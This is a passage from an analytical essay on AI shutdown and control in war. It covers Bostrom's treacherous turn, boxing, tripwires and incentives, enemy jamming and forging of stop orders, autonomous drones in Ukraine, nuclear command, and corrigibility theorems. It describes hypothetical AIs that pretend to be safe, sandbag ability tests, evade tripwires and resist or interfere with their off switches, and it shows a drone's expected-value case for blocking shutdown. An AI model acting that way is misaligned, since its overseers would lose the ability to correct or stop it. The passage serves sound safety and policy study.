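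Passing tests is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system can pretend to be safe. Suppose, for example, that the testers think a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe system passes every test. If a dangerous system can't pretend and fails half the time, ten passes in a row reduce the chance that the system is dangerous from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If a dangerous system can pretend well enough to pass 99 per cent of the time, the same ten passes reduce the chance only to about 47 per cent.

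An AI can make a treacherous turn without having deliberately waited for the chance. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. It hides nothing during its early tests and does useful work until it becomes clever enough to realize that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

Bostrom describes an AI that turns on its operators because it has become stronger, but in war an AI could also do so because the enemy has weakened its operators. If the enemy destroys a headquarters or cuts the radio link, there may be a few hours when nobody can stop the system, even if it is far short of superintelligence. Its obedience under a working chain of command would be poor evidence of how it would behave during those hours. Testers could simulate this by making the system believe that its operator was gone, though a sufficiently clever system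 might suspect a test.

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, asks what evidence of safety would ever satisfy Bostrom, and compares Bostrom's argument with one from the philosophy of religion. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, which looks like evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand too little to judge whether the suffering is really pointless. Similarly, Bostrom argues that an AI may seem safe without being safe, so its apparent safety is not good evidence that it is safe.

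If we took this seriously, Danaher says, we might have to suspect that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson was already dangerous and biding its time. One response is that this is absurd and we should go on trusting careful tests, just as we expect the sun to rise tomorrow even though, as Hume argued, past sunrises don't prove that it will. The opposite response is that a superintelligence really would have options that seem outlandish to us, so we should be extremely cautious about building one.

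The comparison with the sun is weak because a scheming machine, unlike the sun, has a reason to look reliable. But how suspicious we are of a system should depend on what it can do. Nobody had grounds to think that Watson could form a secret long-term plan, so nobody needed to explain away its good behaviour. Evidence that a system can't plan or deceive is therefore more reassuring than a longer record of obedience, although Bostrom points out that a clever system might fail ability tests on purpose.

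Bostrom also suggests looking inside the machine for evidence of the "conception of deception", the moment when an AI first forms the intention to hide its aims. That moment might be brief, since the AI could quickly conceal what it had realised. Inspecting a series of gradually more capable systems would help, because the first ones able to deceive would probably do it badly. An army that rushed from a simple system to a very capable one would lose the chance to catch deception at that early stage.

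### Boxing

Bostrom doesn't think tests of behaviour can settle the matter, so he looks for methods that don't rely on them. He divides these into capability control and motivation selection, and says at least one must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent. He treats capability control mostly as a temporary aid. *Superintelligence 13* makes the same point about boxing, stunting and tripwires, which seem only to stall a superintelligence until someone less careful builds one without them.

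Boxing confines an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few approved channels. Physical boxing removes equipment such as robot arms. Informational boxing keeps the AI off communications networks and restricts its messages, in the extreme case to yes-or-no answers. Bostrom likes physical boxing as an extra precaution because it is easy, works with many kinds of AI and is unlikely to make things worse. But someone has to read the AI's answers, and he warns that people "are not secure systems". A tighter box also makes the AI less useful, and a completely isolated AI would be almost useless.

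Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give a mathematical reason to doubt that containment can be perfect. They imagine a checker that reads any program, along with its input, and decides whether running it would harm people. For any computation, we can write a program that runs the computation and then harms someone. This program does harm only if the computation finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in every case, so the checker can't exist.

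The proof shows that no checker can be right about every program, but it still allows for one that blocks whatever it can't clear, or for a power cut, which requires no prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might work with a small rate of error. They note that engineers can already verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, but a drone's flight controls might fit within them. An army's checker would have a harder task because weapons exist to harm people, so it would need to distinguish permitted harm from other harm. The same kind of proof shows that no algorithm can always make that distinction.

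Boxing, or isolating an AI from the outside world, suits a planning system at a headquarters fairly well, because a machine with no network connection is also harder for an enemy to reach. At the front, isolation makes a system harder to use. Bostrom compares an AI that gives people a blueprint to inspect with one that carries out the work itself, and thinks the time saved by the second is hardly worth giving up strong isolation. A commander could reasonably disagree, since the enemy may act while people are still inspecting the blueprint.

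*Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, a LessWrong post on the TED talk, points out that even a perfect box wouldn't stop other people, such as terrorists, from building an unfriendly AI and releasing it. In war, the operator knows that at least one group has a motive to use an AI against it, and fear of that group is a reason to release its own AI from the box early.

### Incentives and the operator's survival

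Incentive methods leave an AI able to do harm but are meant to make cooperation the better choice. Bostrom gives the example of a charitable foundation, which obeys the law partly because the authorities could fine it or shut it down. Such methods work only if others are strong enough to punish the AI, and he thinks the first superintelligence might be too powerful for that. In war, an enemy may be strong enough to punish a system but attack it however it behaves, so the threat of attack gives the system no reason to behave well.

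A project could also reward the AI itself. In Bostrom's scheme, the AI's final goal is to receive secret number sequences, or "reward tokens", which the project hands out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates. The next token provides 99 per cent of all the value the AI could ever get, and the one after it provides 99 per cent of the rest. If rebelling carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries a risk below 1 per cent, the AI should always cooperate. On a scale where 1 is the most the AI could get, cooperating is worth about 0.99. Even if rebelling secured all the later tokens for certain, it would be worth at most

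0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.98

to two decimal places.

Bostrom doubts that the AI would trust its operator to keep paying. The operator might change his mind, raise the standard, fail to notice good work or become incapacitated. A commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies adds "regime change". An enemy may be trying to incapacitate the operator and bring down the regime at the same time. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a missile will destroy the headquarters, and all the tokens with it, before the next payment. Cooperating is now worth no more than 0.95. If the AI could seize the tokens first with only a 2 per cent risk of losing them, rebelling would be worth about 0.98, so the enemy would have made a loyal system disloyal without touching its software.

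In another of Bostrom's examples, the AI's final goal is that nobody ever presses a particular red button in a command bunker. The operator can therefore threaten to press it. The button needn't be connected to anything, because the AI's goal is to prevent the pressing itself. If enemy troops captured the bunker, they could make the same threat. If they only came close, the AI would have a strong reason to keep fighting even after its operator had ordered a surrender.

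Bostrom also considers an incentive that an enemy couldn't seize. An AI that thinks it may be living in a computer simulation might behave well in case the simulators reward good behaviour. He calls this "anthropic capture", and thinks it could work on an AI whose goal takes few resources to satisfy. Since armies often hold exercises, a military AI would also have an ordinary reason to suspect that a situation wasn't real. That suspicion would probably weaken as evidence of a real war built up, when the operator would most need it to restrain the AI.

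### Stunting and the need to win

Stunting limits an AI's intelligence or its information, for example by running it on slow hardware with little memory. Bostrom thinks an AI with too few limits might work out how to make itself smarter, while one with too many would be just another piece of dumb software. Withholding information is also unreliable, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little. If one project stunts its AI enough to make it safe, another project may produce a superintelligence slightly later.

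In war, the other project may belong to the enemy. A drone that thinks slowly will lose to one that thinks quickly, so each side has a reason to remove limits as soon as it suspects the other has done so. In the minefield example, a drone with only a 0.1 chance of dodging a stop order did better to obey it. Stunting would help keep that chance low, but the skills a drone needs to dodge an enemy missile may be hard to separate from those that would let it dodge its operator.

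Limits on information fit military practice better. Armies already tell people only what they need to know, and an enemy who captures a drone can learn less from it if it holds little information. But the operator might withhold something the drone needs to recognise a genuine order. A drone with no information about peace talks, for example, has less evidence that an unexpected order to cease fire is genuine.

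### An alarm that an enemy can set off

A tripwire tests an AI, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down if it finds signs of danger. Bostrom describes three kinds. A behaviour tripwire might detect an attempt to leave the box, an ability tripwire reacts when the AI improves unexpectedly fast, and a content tripwire checks its internal processes for signs such as a change in its final values. Designers can also set up a "honeypot", a false temptation that a well-behaved AI would ignore. Bostrom thinks tripwires are important during development but doubts that they could hold a full superintelligence. They also do no good if impatient managers switch the system back on without finding out what went wrong.

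Like the circuit breaker in the Flash Crash, a tripwire can stop a system without a person's intervention. This is useful if the operator is asleep, dead or out of contact, but an enemy who can produce the warning signs can stop the system too. In that case the tripwire may still be working as its designers intended, since an enemy's interference with the AI could be a good reason to shut it down.

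Attacks on the tripwire can make its alarms less informative, even if each attack causes only a short pause. Suppose that in peacetime a tripwire goes off twice a year, once for a real fault and once by accident. An alarm then has a one-in-two chance of being real. If an enemy sets it off another 98 times, the chance falls to one in a hundred. Officers under attack will probably begin to restart the system without investigating, as Bostrom's impatient managers do, or disconnect the tripwire, and they would then miss the real fault.

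The designers could make an alarm restrict the system instead of shutting it down completely. A missile battery, for example, might keep tracking aircraft but require a person to approve each shot. The enemy would then gain less from a false alarm, and officers would have less reason to disconnect the tripwire. But if the fault were real, a partly working system could do more harm than one that had stopped.

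### Rules and limited ambitions

In the talk, Bostrom says that people shouldn't expect to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, so it must be "fundamentally on our side", meaning humanity's, to be safe even after it escapes. A military system has to side with some people against others, and each of his four methods of motivation selection has to account for that difference.

Direct specification means writing down the rules or values that the AI should follow. Bostrom's example of the rule-based kind is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 story. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Bostrom asks how a robot should weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many, and what counts as harm. In the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), Danaher suggests that a robot might obey the law by putting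 everyone into an artificial coma. Human legal systems avoid such results partly because judges and juries apply common sense and legislators can revise laws that work badly.

Asimov's laws would not work for a weapon. The first forbids it to fire at people, and the second requires it to obey human beings, including enemy soldiers. An army would have to replace "human beings" with something like "authorised commanders", and then specify who is authorised after a coup or when two generals disagree. An enemy could also look for cases the programmers overlooked and create them on purpose, whereas a robot in ordinary use would meet them by accident.

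A machine whose final goal is to follow its operator's current orders would resemble what Bostrom calls a "genie", an AI that carries out one command and then waits for the next. He argues that a stop button on a genie works only for less serious failures. If carrying out the present command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore any order to stop.

Domesticity means giving an AI the goal of acting only on a small scale and in limited ways. Bostrom's main example is an "oracle" that answers questions and otherwise tries to have little effect on the world. He thinks such a goal may be easier to specify than a full set of human values, though the AI would have to judge the size of an effect as we do.

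Of the control methods Bostrom lists, domesticity, which limits the scope of a system's goals, seems to be the one an enemy damages least. A weapon can't aim to have little effect on its targets, but its goal could cover only one area, one type of target and one afternoon. It would then have little reason to stay on after that afternoon, and it would stop even if jamming kept its operator from reaching it. The enemy could still benefit by learning the limits and waiting just outside them, which would make commanders want to widen the limits.

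### Whose values the system learns

Indirect normativity gives an AI a procedure for working out what to value. Bostrom's sample goal is roughly to achieve what we would have wished if we had thought about it long and hard. He considers this approach very important because the superintelligence could do much of the difficult thinking for us. But the procedure has to be right, and in war people would disagree about who "we" are. If the word covers all humanity, the system might conclude that its owner's war is unjust and refuse to fight. If it covers only one country, other countries have a reason to stop the system before it starts.

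An enemy can also interfere with what the system learns. If the system works out people's wishes from evidence such as their words or choices, an enemy may be able to fake that evidence. The system could then act against its operator while trying to do what the operator wants. For example, it might ignore a genuine stop order because the false evidence had led it to conclude that its operator wouldn't really want it to stop.

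Bostrom sees indirect normativity as a possible way to reduce conflict. He says designers could build a "sovereign", an AI with an open-ended mandate, that gives no person or group special influence. People might agree to it more easily because nobody would know in advance whom its decisions would favour. Such a sovereign would "resist any attempt to corrupt or alter its original agenda", including attempts by its builders. Bostrom counts this resistance as an advantage. It could be one if the agenda were right, since neither an enemy nor a corrupt operator could take over the machine, but the builders would have no way to correct a wrong agenda.

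Augmentation starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives, such as a human's, and makes it more intelligent. Bostrom says this wouldn't work for an AI built from scratch, and that the process might corrupt the original motives. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* adds that it could exaggerate existing flaws. An army might want to start with a loyal soldier, who understands what a surrender is and whose orders count, but soldiers can change sides, and an enemy can threaten their families. And since survival is usually one of a person's final goals, an augmented soldier could resist shutdown even if survival served no other goal.

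### Combined safeguards

Bostrom recommends considering combinations of methods, and says several independent safeguards should improve the odds. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both fail only one time in a hundred. But an enemy can make several fail for the same reason. One strike on a headquarters could kill the people who guard the box, destroy the reward tokens and leave nobody to investigate an alarm. A time limit inside the machine would still work after that strike, if the designers had succeeded in giving the machine the goal of stopping.

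## How an enemy can press, forge or block the shutdown signal

Most off switches depend on a message from outside the machine, unlike a built-in time limit, which gives an enemy nothing to intercept. An enemy can capture a control station and press the switch itself, forge an order that the system accepts as the operator's, or jam the link by transmitting so much noise on the same frequencies that the receiver can't pick out the order. The first two attacks stop a system that should have kept running, while jamming can keep one running after its operator has tried to stop it.

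### Weighing the two errors

Even without an enemy, an off switch can fail because nobody presses it when they should or because someone presses it without good cause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Stopping an escalator without good cause can injure riders, but anyone may still press the button. This makes sense because a needless stop is usually harmless and hardly anyone gains by causing one.

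An air-defence battery does have enemies who would gain by stopping it. A simple formula, which is not Bostrom's, shows what its designers have to weigh. Over one mission, the expected loss from a given switch is

p(1 − a)R + e·b·D

- *p* is the chance that the operator needs to stop the system.
- *a* is the chance that the operator's order works.
- *R* is the loss if the operator needs to stop the system and can't.
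- *e* is the chance that the enemy tries to stop it.
- *b* is the chance that the enemy succeeds.
- *D* is the loss if the enemy disables the system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p = 0.001, R = 1,000, e = 0.3 and D = 10. An open switch responds to almost any stop order, while a hardened one blocks most enemies but also fairly often fails to work for the operator.

| Switch | Loss from failed stops | Loss from enemy stops | Total |
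|---|---|---|---|
| Open (a = 0.99, b = 0.5) | 0.01 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Hardened (a = 0.7, b = 0.05) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Hardening is clearly better here, even though it makes the operator's order thirty times as likely to fail. It reduces the expected loss from enemy stops by 1.35 and adds an expected loss of 0.00029 × R from failed shutdown orders, so it is no longer better once R exceeds about 4,650.

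Commanders would find it hard to learn from experience which side of that line they were on. In 100 missions, the enemy would visibly disable a system with an open switch about 15 times, while a hardened switch would have only about a 3 per cent chance of failing even once when the operator needed it. About 97 in 100 commanders would therefore see only benefits from hardening. This would be true even if R were 100,000, when the hardened switch would have an expected loss of about 30 and the open one only 2.5. Designers would get plenty of evidence for hardening from frequent attacks, but they may have to justify an open switch with estimates of a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

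The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but an enemy may be able to raise it. For example, it could feed a missile battery false radar tracks so that the battery targets its own side's aircraft, and then jam the order to stop. With the other numbers unchanged, the open switch is better if *p* exceeds about 0.0047. An enemy that can cause the emergency can also choose when it happens, so *a* may be lowest when the operator most needs the order to work.

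### What authentication can repair

Better engineering can sometimes reduce both errors. Authentication lets a system check who sent an order. In one common method, the operator and the system share a secret key. The operator's equipment uses the key and the text of the order to calculate a code, which it sends with the order. The system repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. An enemy without the key would have to guess the code, and a long enough code makes guessing it practically impossible.

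An enemy could still record a genuine stop order and send it again the next day. Designers prevent this by putting a serial number or the time into each order, so the system rejects old ones. If a hundred drones share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a crashed drone can also forge orders to the other ninety-nine. Digital signatures avoid this because they use two keys. Headquarters keeps the one that signs orders, and each drone carries only the one that checks them.

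If authentication gives *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.05, the expected loss falls to 0.18, lower than for either switch in the table. An army whose stop orders can be forged can therefore use authentication to make the system harder for the enemy to stop, while losing little of its own control.

But *b* doesn't fall to zero. A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key, and that person might be a traitor, a prisoner forced to sign, or an officer who believed a false report. An enemy who captures the machine can skip the order and cut the power. Authentication can also cause a genuine order to fail, because officers can lose keys and clocks can drift apart.

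Jamming is a different problem, because a drone that receives no message has no signature to check. It may have flown behind a hill, the enemy may be jamming it, or a missile may have destroyed its headquarters. Headquarters can send a signed message every few seconds so that the drone can detect when the link fails, but the drone still can't determine what its operator would have ordered.

Designers can make jamming harder by switching rapidly between frequencies or by controlling the drone over a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries no radio signal to jam, but it adds weight and limits how far the drone can fly. Any link can still fail, so designers have to decide what the drone should do if it loses contact.

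### What the system does when the link fails

When the link fails, the system's main choices are to stop, return, continue or self-destruct. Suppose authentication is perfect and the enemy's jamming works half the time. With *e* at 0.3, the link then fails in 15 per cent of missions. If the system stops whenever the link fails, the operator can always stop it, but successful jamming also stops it, and the expected loss is 1.5. If the system continues, jamming can't disable it, but a genuine stop order fails 15 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.15.

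With these numbers, continuing is better until R reaches 10,000. If the enemy can try to jam the link every time the operator needs to stop the system, and still succeeds half the time, that threshold drops to 3,000. So even with perfect authentication, designers face the original trade-off when they choose what the system does by default if it loses the link.

| Default | What it protects | What can go wrong |
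|---|---|---|
| Stop | The operator's ability to stop the system | The enemy can stop it by jamming |
| Return | The machine, for later use | The enemy ends the mission, may mislead the machine's navigation, and may follow it to its base |
| Continue | The mission | The operator can't recall the machine |
| Self-destruct | Secrets and captured equipment | Jamming or a broken antenna destroys the machine |

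What counts as stopping depends on the machine. A program in a data centre can halt where it is, but an aircraft has to land or fall. Many civilian drones therefore fly back to their launch point when they lose contact. Returning is less attractive in war, especially if the drone is carrying a live warhead and the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. Self-destruction makes the most sense when the enemy capturing the machine would be worse than losing it, such as when it holds valuable software.

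Designers can also combine defaults. A drone might return if it loses the link before its operator has approved a target, and continue if the loss comes afterwards. A missile battery could fall back to tracking without firing, much as it might after a tripwire alarm. Partial defaults like these reduce D and leave the operator with less to fear from a system that keeps running.

ARI, an American policy group, argued in April 2026 that lost communications are the strongest case for autonomy, because an autonomous machine can keep working when a non-autonomous one would become useless. It added that people also have "no way to recall actions" when communications are lost.

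### How jamming has pushed drones in Ukraine towards autonomy

Both armies in Ukraine use jamming heavily. No one needs to choose what an ordinary remote-controlled drone does when it loses its control signal. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that if jamming disrupts the signal, the drone "will crash uselessly into the countryside". The enemy can therefore stop the drone without forging a shutdown order.

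One remedy is to let the drone fly the last part of its attack by itself. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Ukrainian forces could often hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The figures draw on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology. Some of the gain also came from relying less on the pilot's skill, not from resisting jamming. Still, a gain that large helps explain why armies wanted the technology.

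Few drones had AI guidance at the time. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and only 10,000 of them definitely used it. CSIS found that people still made the decision to attack. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Stepanenko (2 June 2025) listed getting past jamming among the possible benefits of AI drones for both sides, but as the title indicates, AI had not yet transformed the battlefield.

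The "continue" default soon entered mass production with the Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in 2026, describes how the operator locks on to a target in the video feed and software then follows it by its contrast and movement, without recognising what it is. If the link fails after that, the drone completes the attack, so an operator who notices at the last moment that the target is a civilian car can't call it off. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. At that rate, even if only one attack in a thousand needed to be called off, that would happen about twice a month.

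The Russian V2U drone carries a small Nvidia computer that can search for targets and select one. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link. As CSIS puts it, "there is no signal to jam". Without a radio link, neither the drone's operators nor an enemy can send it a shutdown signal.

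CSIS also describes a reported incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones chose their targets and coordinated without an operator. But a person might have redirected them, since V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems. That explanation is much less plausible for the drones without modems.

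On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, Ukrainian experts think the drones were fully autonomous because they had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was also flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting a radio signal. Investigators believe it was programmed to fly to the petrol station and then pick a target, such as a propane tank. It missed and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

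Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The technical evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, each with an Nvidia computer, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack, and a missing antenna is easier to verify than a claim about software.

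The Zaporizhzhia drones also show that a machine can be safe from jamming and still vulnerable to capture. According to Meduza, the computer had no encryption, so Ukrainian experts could read its code and see what kinds of targets it was meant to attack. An enemy with that information could build decoys or change the appearance of the real targets. Ukrainian developers encrypt their own drones' software partly so that Russia can't copy it.

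Ukraine may have killed people with autonomous drones in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a reported test near Chasiv Yar in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers, with no human deciding whom to attack. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed it. If he is right, the drones couldn't be recalled even without enemy jamming, because their users had chosen to break contact.

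Such claims will often be hard to check. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video of the attack. No one can test whether such a drone would resist a valid stop order either, because it cannot receive one. Nothing in these reports suggests that a drone had a goal of staying on. Operators could not recall the drones because people had removed the radio or broken the link. The drones are therefore examples of hardening and provide little evidence about Bostrom's argument for self-preservation.

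In September 2026, Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* reported a forecast by Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare expert who advises Ukraine's president. He expects jamming to spread until satellite navigation is impossible across Russia, as he says it already is in Ukraine. Both sides would then need AI to guide their long-range drones. A former defence minister said Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths by late August. By late November, Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* was describing Russian drones and missiles that keep homing on a target after they lose contact with the operator.

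On the invented numbers, removing the radio makes *a* zero, and if it also makes *b* zero, the expected loss is 1.0. That is worse than with a hardened switch but better than with an open one, until R exceeds about 1,500. A small drone that can attack only once does limited damage, so its owner may think R is low. But the owner also decides what counts as a loss. If an army gives little weight to the deaths of civilians on the other side, those deaths barely affect R, and the army will see less reason to keep a working off switch.

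If a drone has no communication link, people can control it only before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that liability then depends only on the instructions people gave beforehand. Those instructions can limit where and when the drone attacks, but nobody can respond if a bus pulls into a targeted petrol station after take-off.

### Always and never

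Nuclear planners have worked on a similar problem for more than seventy years. War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming it the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that measures to improve the "always" side can damage the "never" side, and vice versa. If a first strike could make a country's weapons unusable, its enemies would have a strong reason to strike early. Feaver calls the loss of usable weapons "fail impotent". This failure corresponds to D in the formula, while an accidental or unauthorised explosion corresponds to R, which is enormous for nuclear weapons.

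The best-known safeguard on the "never" side is the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs in the early 1960s, partly because it had stationed nuclear weapons with allies. On one allied airfield, inspectors had found a nuclear-armed plane with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and only one young American sentry to stop him from taking off. Later PALs could permanently disable a weapon after too many wrong codes, so a thief couldn't keep guessing.

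American commanders resisted PALs for years but eventually accepted them, because locked weapons could be spread over more places without a loss of control, making it harder for an enemy to destroy them all. The lock therefore helped with "always" as well as "never". Like an authenticated stop order, the lock was better than a simple choice between open and closed. The Navy's missile submarines were a harder case because a code might not reach them underwater in time, so for decades the Navy relied on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew.

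People can also defeat a lock that gets in their way. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which stricter control from above gives subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors don't know about. According to a famous story, the US Air Force set the unlock code for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, pointed out that the story confuses PALs with other systems for controlling the weapons' use. But if the story is true of those systems, it is a good example of the paradox, because the crews would have had a code that they could never lose but that anyone else could easily guess.

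A government can also protect the "always" side by giving lower commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes such "pre-delegation" under President Eisenhower as authorising action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". Launching a drone that will choose its own target is similar on a much smaller scale. Pre-delegation makes a strike on the leadership less useful to an enemy, but Feaver warns that it raises the risk of unauthorised use or a mistake in the confusion of battle. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues that delegating early in a crisis endangers stability between states.

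The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system as a default in case it lost its leaders. By most published accounts, the system went into service in the mid-1980s. Leaders could activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic, but most say a person had to take the final step.

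The Soviet Perimeter system treated silence as a reason to continue only when combined with other evidence, so neither jamming Moscow's communications nor a single false sensor reading would have been enough. A drone's designers could likewise let it continue without a link only if it also had good evidence that the enemy was jamming. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who expected retaliation to happen without them had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the decision would have fallen to a handful of officers who knew very little about what was going on outside.

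Nuclear missiles in flight are the closest parallel to an off switch that an enemy also wants to press. The United States fits a destruct mechanism to the missiles it test-fires, so that controllers can destroy one that goes off course. It leaves the mechanism off missiles that carry nuclear warheads, so nobody could take back a mistaken launch. A common argument against fitting one is that an enemy who learned the code could destroy the missiles in flight.

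### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Before launch, nuclear command mostly protects an order to start. The weapon stays inert until the order arrives, so jamming the order prevents a launch, which is usually the safer failure. An autonomous drone is already in action when its operator wants to stop it. If the link is lost, the drone keeps going unless its designers have made it stop in that case, so they can't assume that losing the link is safe.

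The nuclear system also has people throughout the chain of command who can doubt an order. Feaver said that engineers have been able for decades to take people out of the launch sequence altogether, and that every generation of leaders has understood this would be "foolhardy in the extreme". People add risks, but they can also catch mistakes, which is why he favours reforms that give them more time. A swarm of cheap drones has no crew on board, and more time to decide doesn't help an operator who can't reach them.

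Most importantly, a warhead doesn't plan. A PAL's designers have to outwit thieves and disloyal officers, but the bomb won't help anyone pick the lock, and it won't hide from a signal. With a machine that plans, *a* depends on the machine's behavior as well as on the engineers, the crews and the enemy. Engineers might measure *a* at 0.97 in a test of the radio and the codes, but it could be far lower in the field if the machine had learned to stay out of range.

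The default for a lost link also affects such a machine's incentives. If the machine keeps running when the link is lost, it benefits from losing the signal. If it stops, a machine with a reason to stay on has a reason to keep the link working, though it might also try to disable the rule that makes it stop. Stopping by default therefore gives the machine less reason to evade its operator, but it also gives an enemy the easiest way to stop the machine.

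## Designs that accept shutdown, tested against a hostile presser

Researchers have proposed several ways to build a machine that would not resist its operator's stop order. Nearly all of these designs assume that whoever presses the off switch is entitled to press it. Where an enemy may interfere, the machine should also keep the switch working for its operator, and the enemy should not be able to exploit the machine's willingness to stop.

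### The conditions for corrigibility

In 2015, Nate Soares and three co-authors set out the conditions for a corrigible agent. In Thorstad's summary, such an agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

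Soares and colleagues also wrote a more formal list for an agent with a shutdown button, which Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
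5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The formal list doesn't specify who presses the button. A missile battery that followed it literally would have no reason to keep a saboteur away from its button, and would shut down if he pressed it. Holtman's definition is better suited to war, because it requires the agent to accept changes only from "authorized parties". But then either the machine or a lock on the switch has to check who is authorised.

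### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem in 2024 that shows why the conditions are hard to satisfy. Thornley imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. The agent's choice changes only how likely the button is to be pressed, not what would follow if it were or weren't.

The theorem has six assumptions. Five are common in decision theory:

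- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It would rather have a higher chance of the better prospect.
- Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.

The sixth condition is that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has interfered with the button. Given all six, an agent that prefers the unpressed prospect will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the pressed prospect will press the button itself.

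The minefield drone has a 0.9 chance of getting its map finished if it stays on and a 0.2 chance if it stops. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone presses the button if the drone leaves it alone. The overall chance of a finished map is then 0.55. If the drone can cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent, that rises to 0.83. Even a much smaller preference for staying on would lead it to interfere, because the theorem attaches no penalty to interfering. If interfering used up fuel, a slight preference might not be enough.

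An army might welcome a drone that prefers to stay on, because it will guard its off switch against a saboteur. But the drone will also guard the switch against its operator, for the same reason.

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and it can also matter in itself to an agent that cares about people's wishes. Such an agent may dislike defying a request even if the outcome is otherwise the same, which violates the sixth assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike interfering with their buttons. Thorstad replies that agents would need this training only if they were otherwise inclined to ignore people's requests, and that the theorem doesn't show that they are.

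Respecting people's wishes could in principle mean respecting only the operator's wishes. A request's value as evidence depends on how likely it is to be genuine, and a simple game can quantify this relationship.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants to benefit a human but isn't sure how. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is *U*. It can bypass the human and act at once, which is worth E[U], the plan's average value given the robot's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by announcing the plan and waiting while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

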